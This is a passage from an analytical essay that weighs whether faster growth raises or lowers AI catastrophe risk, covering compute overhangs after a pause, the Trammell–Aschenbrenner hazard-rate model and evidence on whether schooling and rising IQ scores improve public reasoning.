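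In a comment on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk*, Logan estimated how large the jump might be. He assumed a three-year pause in which three new generations of chips appear, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. Better algorithms might multiply this by another 64, since hobbyists and companies would keep improving existing models. If budgets also doubled every year, the first large training run after the pause would be effectively about 32,000 times bigger than the last one before it. This estimate holds only if the pause hardly affects these trends.

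*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also warns that cheap hardware would let more organisations build a dangerous system, including some too poor to employ a safety team. It considers slowing chip progress, but notes that chipmakers have strong incentives to refuse.

There is little historical evidence for a jump of this kind. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case where an outside event stopped a technology's progress, its main input kept improving, and rapid catch-up followed. The nearest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. From 1963, jet-powered cars raised the record very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to the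 old trend. Fibre-optic cables showed a clearer pause and leap, but their pause came from a technical problem within the field that took three simultaneous changes to solve.

The researcher suggested some reasons why overhangs are rare. Temporary bans often become permanent or give way to stricter rules, and investors and students who leave a field during a ban may not come back. A pause also cuts demand for the input the field uses. This hardly mattered for the land speed record, because fast cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, but AI is a major part of the market for advanced chips. *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* (August 2023) argues that a pause would reduce demand for everything AI research uses, leading to less chip research, fewer new factories, less supporting infrastructure and fewer people entering the field. Many of the remaining steps would still have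 to be done in sequence after the pause, so developers might need years to use up the spare capacity.

Several commenters thought this reply went too far, because Nvidia also sells chips for games, robots will need chips, and companies would keep buying hardware to run the models they already had. One argued that the answer depends on what people pause. Stopping all AI research would remove most of the demand, he thought, but banning only the largest training runs, which seemed to him the most anyone could hope for, would leave about 90% of the overhang problem.

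Graphics chips are a partial precedent. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes the years before ChatGPT as an overhang of untapped potential. AI Impacts would not count this as an overhang, because no outside event had stopped work on neural networks. But gamers did pay for a buildup of hardware that AI made little use of at the time and would later need. Today gamers could not pay for anything close to the present rate of expansion. A complete halt to AI would therefore probably slow that expansion considerably, whereas a halt to training alone might not, since customers would still compete for scarce capacity to run existing models.

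### How large is the spillover now?

Whether faster progress outside AI still speeds up AI depends partly on how much of AI's improvement comes from more computing power, which other industries supply, and how much comes from better algorithms. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies this method to groups of models of similar ability and also measures how much ability rises over time for the same compute.

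The estimates differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found algorithms becoming two to six times as efficient each year, while compute grew about fivefold. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that at the frontier, compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over its sample period and shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) starts from an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that between 2012 and 2023 algorithms contributed a factor of 22,000 and compute a factor of roughly ten million. Because the two factors multiply, if each contributed a tenfold gain, each would count as half the progress. On that scale, the three estimates compare as follows.

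| Estimate | Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, as cited by Gundlach and colleagues | about 10,000,000 times | 22,000 times | nearly two fifths |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 5 times a year | 2 to 6 times a year | three tenths to just over half |
| *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* | close to 5,000 times | 7.5 times | about a fifth |

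Some estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and at the top of that range compute would contribute much less than algorithms.

Gundlach and his colleagues doubt that the gains from better algorithms can be neatly separated from the gains from more compute. They trained small language models with various improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each model needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared, at several sizes, an older kind of network called the LSTM with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the better design gave a larger advantage to developers who had more compute. The switch to transformers,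 together with a better division of compute between model size and training data, accounted for 88% of the gains that the team could reconstruct.

The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than today's large models, so the results for large systems are extrapolations. If those extrapolations hold, a laboratory with excellent ideas but no new chips would progress much more slowly than the table suggests, and AI progress would depend more on the industries that supply it.

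AI may still depend less on general progress than this suggests. Compute can grow because chips improve or because companies spend more on them, which requires willing investors but no new invention. AI companies now buy so many chips that much of the research to improve them is also a response to AI. A breakthrough in chip manufacturing would help AI developers almost immediately, while one in vaccines or housing would help them mainly by making the economy richer, which would leave more money to invest.

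AI could also depend less on other people's work by doing more of its own research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that better algorithms come from ordinary research and engineering, which AI might automate relatively early, and that developers can use an improvement in the next training run. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to grow gradually. Anthropic's tests of its automated safety researchers covered only selected problems, so they do not show how much of a laboratory's work AI could take over.

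Automated researchers still need computers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) contains a model in which compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the pace of research. In the model, AI also speeds up its own development. With the same compute, research runs ten times as fast when AI surpasses human scientists in every field as it did when AI had just automated coding, 18 months earlier.

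The model's equations also roughly show how much the supply of chips contributes. If compute stopped growing at the start and its division among uses stayed the same, the 18 months would become about 32. If compute doubled once a year, they would become about 22. These results depend heavily on the assumed effect of compute on the pace of research, which nobody has measured well. If the pace of research rose in direct proportion to compute, and the model still gave 18 months at normal growth, stopping compute growth would stretch that to about five years.

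## The case that richer societies buy more safety

Economic growth gives AI developers more money and better chips, but it also tends to make people willing to give up a larger share of their consumption for safety. Economists call this a wealth effect. A family that already has most of what it wants might spend a tenth of its income on a safer car, but a family that struggles to buy food won't. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this effect and conclude that speeding up all technologies together usually makes humanity more likely to survive in the long run. Their model covers every catastrophe that people might cause, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so how well it applies to AI depends on whether AI's dangers behave as they assume.

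### Adding up the danger

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the chance of survival is e^(−X), where e is about 2.718. A hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If there were no danger after that, the chance of survival would be e^(−0.1), or about 90%. If the 0.1% hazard never ended, cumulative risk would be infinite and the chance of survival would be zero. Humanity therefore has a long future only if the hazard rate falls towards zero, and falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite. (Natural disasters are left out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the natural risk of extinction below one in 870,000 a year.)

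They begin with pure state risk, where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If a society spends 20 years at a stage with a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, that stage adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. If the society moves twice as fast, it spends 10 years there and adds 0.05.

The general argument adds up the risk over levels of technology instead of over years. Write A for the level of technology, δ(A) for the hazard rate at that level, and Ȧ for the speed at which technology advances. A small advance dA then takes a time of dA/Ȧ, so

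X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ (δ(A) / Ȧ) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any range of technologies cannot raise X, and lowers it if X is finite. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount, so catastrophe remains certain, although a permanent acceleration might make X finite.

This holds even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last for a while. An acceleration makes people face the same dangers sooner and for less time, though those living through it might see the hazard rate climb and think the acceleration was a mistake. But the gain in technology has to last. A boost that disappears after a year, leaving later progress where it would have been, may only make that year more dangerous.

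On this argument, permanent stagnation is the worst case because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 state. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the next century's nuclear standoffs and biological dangers again. If this happened enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

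### A planner who can pay for safety

So far nothing in the argument gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. The second part of the model therefore adds a planner, who stands in for government and decides what share x of possible consumption people will enjoy. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for services such as pandemic detection or by banning dangerous ways of producing things. The hazard rate becomes

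δ = c × A^α × x^β

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. In the authors' worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it by three quarters.

They assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society that froze its consumption and put every further gain into safety would become steadily safer. Without this assumption, a society could prevent a catastrophe only by letting its consumption fall towards zero, which would also be ruinous, so the speed of growth would make no difference.

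The planner values the near future more than the distant future, and values each extra unit of consumption less as people get richer. The curvature parameter γ (gamma) measures how quickly that value falls. If consumption doubles, the value of one more unit drops by 50% when γ is 1, by about 65% when γ is 1.5, and by 75% when γ is 2.

At first people are poor and the planner sacrifices nothing, so the hazard rate rises with technology. As people grow richer, giving up some consumption hurts less and a catastrophe would destroy a more valuable future, so the planner begins to cut x and the hazard rate falls. This rise and fall is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and later falls as a country grows richer. Faster growth makes the decline come sooner. If people expect the faster growth, it also makes the planner stricter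 today, because there is more to lose.

Survival is possible in the model only if γ is greater than 1. The planner weighs the benefit of consuming 1% more against the harm from raising the hazard rate by 1%. The benefit is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the harm is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the benefit shrinks as people get richer while the value of the future levels off, so the planner keeps lowering the hazard rate. Because consumption grows exponentially, the hazard rate falls exponentially, and its total over all time is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to keep the total finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a constant level above zero. In both of those cases, a catastrophe is certain eventually.

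Safety improves slowly. With γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year, the hazard rate in the worked example eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, while consumption grows by 0.8%. If technology grew by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, the hazard rate would fall too slowly for anyone to avoid an eventual catastrophe.

The result also holds in another version, where each unit of consumption can cause a catastrophe only if several independent safeguards all fail. The hazard rate then eventually falls by 1% a year on the same figures. With some other formulas, though, the best policy keeps consumption from growing indefinitely, even as technology continues to advance.

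### A ten-year leap

The worked example starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose its parameters so that the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The 0.1% figure comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. Humanity's chance of survival from today onwards is then about 65%, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43.

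Now suppose technology advances ten years overnight, which makes it about 22% more productive. Society skips ten years in which the hazard rate would have risen from 0.1% to about 0.12% a year, adding about 0.011 to cumulative risk. Skipping them multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, raising it from 65% to about 65.7%.

When an earlier draft circulated, some readers objected that the dangerous part of the curve may still lie ahead. In the forum thread *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a commenter asked why anyone would want to reach it faster. The reply was that going faster raises the risk at first but lowers the total risk, though one commenter suggested that this would not hold if the peak were high enough.

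Under pure state risk, a high peak is no reason to go slowly, because a slow society has to cross it too, but it could be a reason never to cross. A society that stopped for good at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average. If crossing carried a 90% risk of extinction, some people would prefer those 1,000 years to a 10% chance of a far longer future.

The objection is stronger as a point about timing. The example's equations imply that the ten-year leap makes a catastrophe in the next 50 years about 0.3 percentage points more likely, because society reaches the most dangerous years sooner. The total risk on the two paths is roughly equal after a century, and all of the net gain comes later. In slides on the model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. The example therefore offers little reassurance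 to someone who mainly wants the people alive today to avoid an AI catastrophe.

### When the danger lies in the step itself

The main danger from AI may be transition risk rather than state risk. To represent this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by Ȧ^ζ, the speed of development raised to a power ζ. A society that develops twice as fast faces a higher hazard rate for half as long. If policy does not respond, the net effect on total risk depends on ζ.

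| ζ | Hazard rate at double speed | Total risk over the same technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | unchanged | half |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times | double |

At a ζ of 1, each experiment carries the same risk whether it happens alone or alongside others, so going faster brings the risk forward without changing the total. The economist Charles Jones assumes a ζ of 1 in his model of AI growth and risk. Acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. Yudkowsky in effect puts ζ above 1 for AI, because he thinks that reaching the same dangerous systems faster leaves people less prepared for them.

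Taking the steps to safe AI faster reduces the danger from having each generation of systems around, because people are exposed to it for less time. But if the danger comes from taking each step, ten steps in five years are at best as safe as ten steps in 20, unless ζ is below 1 or policy responds. Enthusiasts for speed sometimes overlook this distinction. For example, *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the model, argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risk.

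A planner who is already cutting consumption to improve safety will cut it further when development speeds up. This raises the model's threshold for ζ from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the example's values of β and γ. Acceleration could then lower the total risk even when simultaneous experiments are much more dangerous than separate ones. A higher γ lowers the threshold because people feel each cut in consumption more sharply, so the planner makes a smaller extra cut when development speeds up.

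This more favourable threshold applies only once the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption. In the basic example that happens about 25 years from now, so today the threshold would still be 1. The calculation also covers only brief accelerations. It assumes, as the paper notes, that one safety effort can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, because it costs the same however many laboratories handle viruses, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In AI, a method for detecting deception that works on every model would be like wastewater monitoring. Skilled supervision of each training run would be more like protective equipment, and skilled supervisors would be harder to find if every company trained more models at once.

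If all the risk is transition risk, complete and permanent stagnation is safer than any rate of growth, because society never takes the remaining steps. Slowing down provides none of this benefit, since a slower society still takes every step eventually.

Real societies face risk both from the technology they have and from developing more, so there may be a speed that minimizes the total. Suppose the next stage of technology takes ten years at normal speed. Existing technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year. Developing the next stage adds another 0.1% a year at normal speed, and this added risk quadruples whenever the speed doubles. The total risk over the stage is then about 2% at normal speed and 2.5% at either half or double speed. If development were four times as dangerous, the best speed would be half the normal one.

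Trammell and Aschenbrenner put more weight on this idea in their revision of December 2025. In the abstract, they write that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high", and that below this rate there is no conflict between consumption and survival. This is more careful than their 2024 abstract, which said that acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or acceleration itself adds enough danger. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, quotes the revision's statement that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, but tells executives that a pause merely lengthens exposure. That advice does not follow from the quoted passage.

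### Safety on a fixed calendar

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to their main result. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, but x now falls over time as 1/(1 + t)², however rich or advanced society becomes. This fall might represent laws and tools that improve at their own pace. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the safety measures improve too slowly to offset the growth in dangerous technology, so cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible.

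Much of the disagreement with Yudkowsky is about which of these cases AI safety resembles. In his account, safety research moves at a largely fixed pace because it involves long chains of steps that must be done in order, whereas in the model with a planner, society can always buy more safety when technology becomes more dangerous.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models AI specifically and falls between the two. It considers an 18-month period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at almost everything. Both kinds of risk are present, but safety knowledge accumulates, and safety research can continue while AI capabilities stand still. A pause therefore stops transition risk and makes every later system less dangerous, but it also means more time with the current one.

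Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development proceeds at full speed. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning cuts that to 15% if the company moves the computing power it used to improve its models into safety research. The benefit of pausing depends on how much danger still lies ahead and how much the research reduces it, while the added risk depends on how dangerous the current system already is. If the research achieves nothing, a pause always adds risk. By about month 16 or 17, another month of pausing does more harm than good, because the current system is dangerous and there are few later steps left that the research could make safer.

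Gan makes clear that these figures show what the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and are not estimates. They also concern a pause in AI alone, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask about speeding up all technology. But the comparison shows why the two models point in different directions. In the basic model with state risk, nobody gets safer when technology stands still, whereas in Gan's model people can use that time to learn.

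### Rivals instead of a planner

The planner may be the least realistic part of the model, since competing companies and governments make the decisions in the real world. In a 2019 forum discussion of the draft paper *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that the level of consumption is not the key to safety while such rivalries continue, because even a rich state may still spend on war and dangerous technology for fear of being conquered. Another commenter agreed, and thought other readers were changing their minds too much in response to a simple model.

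In the unfinished draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) presents two models of such a race and finds some support for both sides. If racing makes the participants richer, they eventually become rich enough to stop racing, much as the wealth effect would suggest. But the outcome is still often worse than the one a planner would choose, and the teams may invest less in safety. A team with a large enough lead might be able to take every worthwhile precaution and still win. These results are theoretical and don't show how much wealth the participants would need before they stopped.

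Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad policy could reduce or even reverse the benefit of acceleration. They write that slowing down would lower the total risk only if the policy failure were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that growth would otherwise bring. They don't estimate how severe the present failure is, though they cite Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that government policy on existential risk is far from the best even by ordinary cost-benefit standards.

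They also reject one popular use of their work. The *Faster, Please!* article concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". But the model does not support speeding up AI without also advancing the technologies that protect against it, because the main result covers only a balanced acceleration of everything that affects the hazard rate. The model is not an argument against regulation either, since growth makes the planner's world safer partly by bringing severe regulation sooner.

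*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the same wealth effect as a reason to give safety more weight than faster growth, other things equal. It describes how, in this kind of model, a society "pivots to safety" as it grows richer, accepting slower growth in return for a better chance of survival.

Greater concern for the future may also reduce risk more than greater wealth does. Late in the worked example, permanently doubling technology, which takes 35 years at 2% growth, lowers the hazard rate by about 13%. Permanently halving the rate at which the planner discounts the future lowers it by about 43%. With the example's other values unchanged, γ would have to exceed 3 for doubling technology to have the larger effect.

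### Is the danger temporary?

This argument depends on the danger being temporary. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, cumulative risk grows without limit, and faster progress cannot prevent an eventual catastrophe. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", and many longtermists believe that humanity will be much safer if it gets through it. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that longtermists have mostly asserted this without a strong defence.

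Thorstad directed part of his criticism at an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's study, written by Aschenbrenner alone in 2019. In the draft, population growth drives technology, and a planner divides researchers between improving consumer goods and making society safer. The hazard rate depends on how much society consumes and how much safety it produces. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils. But he thinks the most worrying risks probably come from the growth of technology, not consumption, and that without the link to consumption the model gives no strong reason to expect those risks to fall.

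Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to this criticism. The model does answer part of the criticism, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But the hopeful conclusion still assumes that sacrificing consumption reduces the danger faster than technology increases it (β > α). That is plausible for a dangerous factory, which a government can close or surround with safeguards. It is less clear for a discovery like Nielsen's "recipe for ruin", which anyone could follow once it was public. An AI model that anyone can download may be more like the recipe, because no government can be sure of withdrawing every copy.

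Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion well over a decade would reduce that decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. That would remove about a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of the world's consumption over the decade. From these figures, Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β is at least 87 at current levels of spending, far above the 2 in their example. They use the figure only to argue that safety spending has diminishing returns. The first few hundred billion dollars would go to cheap and neglected precautions, so the estimate gives little guidance about a society that had already bought those and faced a more dangerous technology.

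### What people pay for safety

Evidence for the wealth effect is mostly indirect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ, which measures how quickly people value their own extra consumption less as they get richer, at 1.5. They describe this as a central estimate in macroeconomics, and they cite studies of saving, asset prices and decisions about how much to work in support of a value above 1. These studies don't show that governments will spend more of the added wealth on protection from catastrophe.

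The value people place on their own lives bears more directly on the question. Peter Klenow and colleagues estimate that Americans in 2019 valued a year of life at about five times what an average person consumed in a year. The worked example uses a ratio of four for all the countries advanced enough to deploy dangerous technology. In the model, doubling consumption would raise the ratio to about six and a half, making a year of life more than three times as valuable in money. The American estimate cannot confirm that increase because it covers one country in a single year. Confirming it would require comparing richer and poorer populations, or tracking the same population as it grew richer.

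Spending on existential safety has grown from a very low base. Three centuries ago nobody spent anything on preventing humanity from causing its own extinction because, as the historian Thomas Moynihan argues, the idea hardly existed. Ord estimated that by 2020 the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, little more than a millionth of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and many measures that also protect against smaller disasters.

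The wealth effect would produce this growth, but people would also have spent more if they had grown no richer and had only learned about nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. These figures don't separate the two causes. The basic example also doesn't fit the history very well, since its planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner correct this in an appendix, where a modified formula makes some spending worthwhile from early on, while the hazard rate is still rising, and leaves the long-run path almost the same.

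Shulman and Thornley's estimate also makes it less plausible that a lack of wealth is the main obstacle to safety. They estimate that spending $400 billion over ten years would reduce risk that much, and today's governments could already afford it. At the rate Ord estimated, the world would spend $1 billion in that time.

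## The case that better-reasoning societies handle AI better

Today's governments could afford to spend far more on protection against catastrophe than they do, so something other than a lack of money must be limiting their spending. Perhaps voters and officials reason badly about dangers they have never experienced. If progress improves their reasoning, it could lower the risk from AI in a way that extra wealth alone would not.

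### What Yudkowsky meant by the waterline

In his 2009 essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline*, Yudkowsky imagined a teacher who may not mention or hint at religion. Five years after the course, a survey compares how many of the students and how many people in a control group have lost their faith. Yudkowsky asked which general methods of clear thinking would produce a difference between the groups. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, a sign of bad air that would remain if someone removed the bird. He thought the general level of sanity was "really ridiculously low", even among leading scientists, and that a short undergraduate course could cover most of what people were missing.

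The idea doesn't depend on his choice of symptom, which many readers will reject. He named two Nobel laureates, Richard Smalley and Robert Aumann, as people who had evidently not absorbed the course, so he did not intend the waterline to measure intelligence or expertise. He also argued that if all their colleagues had known the basics, someone would have privately corrected the laureates. The waterline therefore depends partly on which mistakes a community leaves uncorrected. An AI company full of brilliant engineers could still release a dangerous system if its managers are used to ignoring awkward questions.

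### Why progress might help

According to this argument, technological progress makes AI safer by improving how well people reason. Progress gives them more schooling, more free time and better tools for finding things out. People who reason better are more likely to recognise that advanced AI could be dangerous, and once enough of them do, developers take more care or governments require them to.

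Holden Karnofsky made a broader case in 2013 on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded, arguing that faster development and "empowerment" around the world improve humanity's chances of an extremely bright future. In his view, faster development may bring a new danger sooner, but it also brings the remedy sooner, so people spend less time exposed to the danger without a remedy. In his example of an engineered pandemic, growth provides the technology and money to manage an outbreak. He thought it might also improve decision-making, which would make the people fighting the outbreak more capable, and mental health, which would leave fewer people wanting to start a pandemic.

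Karnofsky also believed that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from dangers nobody has yet imagined. Nobody can prepare for those individually, so a society's best protection is to be generally competent. He made an exception for cases where people have clearly identified a danger before it is technically possible and have a promising plan for averting it. Slower development could then be safer while they carry out the plan, but he knew of no compelling example. Yudkowsky's view of AI nearly fits this exception, since he thought he could see both the danger and the theory that researchers needed. Someone who accepts his view could agree with Karnofsky about progress in general and still want more time before advanced AI.

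In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued more specifically that faster growth should lead to better decisions because it doesn't make people age faster. If everything people do becomes 1% more efficient, each person gets 1% more education over a lifetime, and society loses less of its accumulated skill to old age and death before it reaches any given technology. Wars and accidents don't speed up in proportion to the economy either, so fewer happen along the way. If the chance of a major war is 1% a year, a society that takes 40 years to reach advanced AI has a 33% chance of fighting one first, compared with 18% for a society that takes 20 years. Christiano expected leaders trying to win a war to choose less safe AI systems.

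When Yudkowsky pressed Christiano for a concrete scenario, Christiano described someone who correctly chooses to wait before running an AI, and a research community that responds to the better argument about which approach is safer. Yudkowsky answered that such projections didn't sound like history, where "jaw-dropping stupidity" usually plays a larger part. A reader suggested that this view of history might reflect hindsight bias. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had evidence that growth improves such decisions.

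### Wisdom for a given level of technology

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, accepts that a richer world is more reflective. But he suspects that a world that reached a given level of wealth and technology quickly would not be more reflective than one that reached it slowly. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had developed technology so fast that they were about to build general AI, their beliefs and institutions would also have improved quickly, but not by as much as centuries of further experience improved them. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

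These are analogies, and the medieval one involves a far larger jump than anyone expects from a better growth policy. But Tomasik's question shows what a defender of growth has to prove. If AI arrives when the world economy reaches a certain size, Yudkowsky's point about reaching the 2013 level of development in 2003 applies, and the fast-growing world is no richer when AI arrives but has had less time to think. Christiano's point about ageing and war supports faster growth, because a slow world has more years in which to lose skilled people or start fighting.

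Tomasik also considers the possibility that AI arrives after a certain total amount of economic activity, which helps the case for growth. Yudkowsky's argument has this form, as in the earlier example of a project that needs thirty years' worth of resources at today's budget. When that project succeeds, an economy growing at 4% a year has reached about 2.2 times its original size, and one growing at 1% about 1.3 times. People in the faster-growing economy have had six fewer years to prepare, but they are about 70% richer. If reasoning improves mainly with wealth, they might be better prepared.

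The case for growth is strongest if progress in other fields barely affects when advanced AI arrives. Growth would then leave the public richer and better educated when AI arrives, without making it arrive much sooner. Tomasik relays Carl Shulman's point that AI technology may be only loosely tied to economic growth.

Tomasik proposes making reflection grow faster than technical power. He thinks education in general speeds up technology as well as wisdom, so he would favour philosophical and cross-disciplinary education, and social science over engineering. For a student choosing between physics with philosophy and electrical engineering, he thinks this slightly favours physics with philosophy. Even direct attempts to improve public reasoning can backfire. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which reward people for accurate predictions, might help officials respond to AI, but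 they would also speed up technology, and a single government could use them to get ahead in an arms race.

He also warns that if most of society slowed down to think while the people pursuing fast breakthroughs carried on, cautious people would have less chance of influencing the result.

### Does schooling make people reason better?

Intelligence tests measure the waterline imperfectly, as Yudkowsky's Nobel laureates show, but researchers have used them to study the effects of schooling in unusual detail. People with more schooling score higher, partly because children who already do well stay in education longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined three kinds of studies designed to separate schooling's effect on scores from this selection effect. The average score on the usual scale is 100, and about two thirds of people score between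 85 and 115.

| Comparison | Participants | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|
| People with similar test scores when young who went on to spend different lengths of time in education | 51,645 | 1.2 points |
| People affected and unaffected by a change in the length of compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 2.1 points |
| Children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 107,204 | 5.2 points |

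The reforms provide perhaps the most useful evidence, because governments changed how long people stayed in school for reasons unrelated to the students' abilities. In Norway, compulsory schooling rose from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. According to *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, a comparison of more than 100,000 young men found a gain of 3.7 points for each extra year. Across all the reform studies, the gains did not noticeably fade with age. But the results apply mainly to people who would otherwise have left school as soon as they could, and don't show what a further year would do for a graduate.

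The other two results need more caution. The gain of 5.2 points was measured mostly in children of about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed such children into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on others (3.8). In the studies that controlled for earlier scores, one childhood test gives only a rough measure of ability, so some of the apparent benefit of education may arise because people who stayed in school longer were already abler than their first score suggested. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* raises this problem for higher education in particular and questions whether university increases intelligence at all.

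A general improvement in reasoning should reach everybody, and there is some evidence that school has this effect. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven. Two years of school affected their test scores more than differences in family circumstances or in the genes associated with test performance. The benefit did not depend on either factor, so school neither widened nor closed the gaps between children.

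None of this research measured whether schooling makes people weigh evidence better on an unfamiliar question such as AI. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not establish whether schooling improves general ability or a set of particular skills. Someone who has learned to solve number puzzles quickly may be no better at judging an AI company's safety claims.

### A century of rising scores, and a reversal

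Average IQ scores rose in much of the world during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combined results from almost 4 million people in 31 countries and found an average rise of 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. That is 28 points in a century, so a typical person in 1913 would score about 72 by the standards of 2013. Most people in 1913 are unlikely to have had such poor judgement, which suggests that much of the gain reflects familiarity with the kind of thinking the tests require.

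The gains slowed in recent decades, and in some countries scores began to fall. Norway has especially good records because nearly all its young men took the same military test. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) used the scores of men born between 1962 and 1991 to compare brothers. Scores rose until about the 1975 birth year and then fell, and both trends appeared within families. That rules out the theory that scores fell because less able parents were having more children, since a younger brother does not systematically inherit worse genes than an older one. Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that something in the environment must have changed, but the research does not identify what.

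The decline in Norwegian test scores may not mean that Norwegians reason worse. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) attributes it mainly to word comprehension and numerical reasoning, and finds no matching fall in general ability. The test has stayed the same since 1954, so it may contain words that young people no longer use, and they now do much of their arithmetic on a device. The paper also finds that the earlier gains were largely specific to particular kinds of test, so anyone who dismisses the decline on these grounds can't cite the earlier rise as proof that people were growing wiser.

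Results from other places are mixed. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, report a decline in reasoning with figures among German secondary school students, after checking that the test measured the same ability in each year. *Executive Function Flynn Effects Are Independent of Psychometric g in Aging Populations* found that scores mostly rose among Europeans over 50 between 2005 and 2022, especially for verbal fluency. Progress has not raised every kind of reasoning, and some rich countries have seen declines even as they grew wealthier.

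Surveys of practical skills measure something closer to what voters need. In its 2023 survey, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, tested about 160,000 adults in 31 countries and economies, 27 of which had taken part in the first round about a decade earlier. According to the OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024), only Finland and Denmark improved significantly in literacy, while eight countries improved in numeracy.

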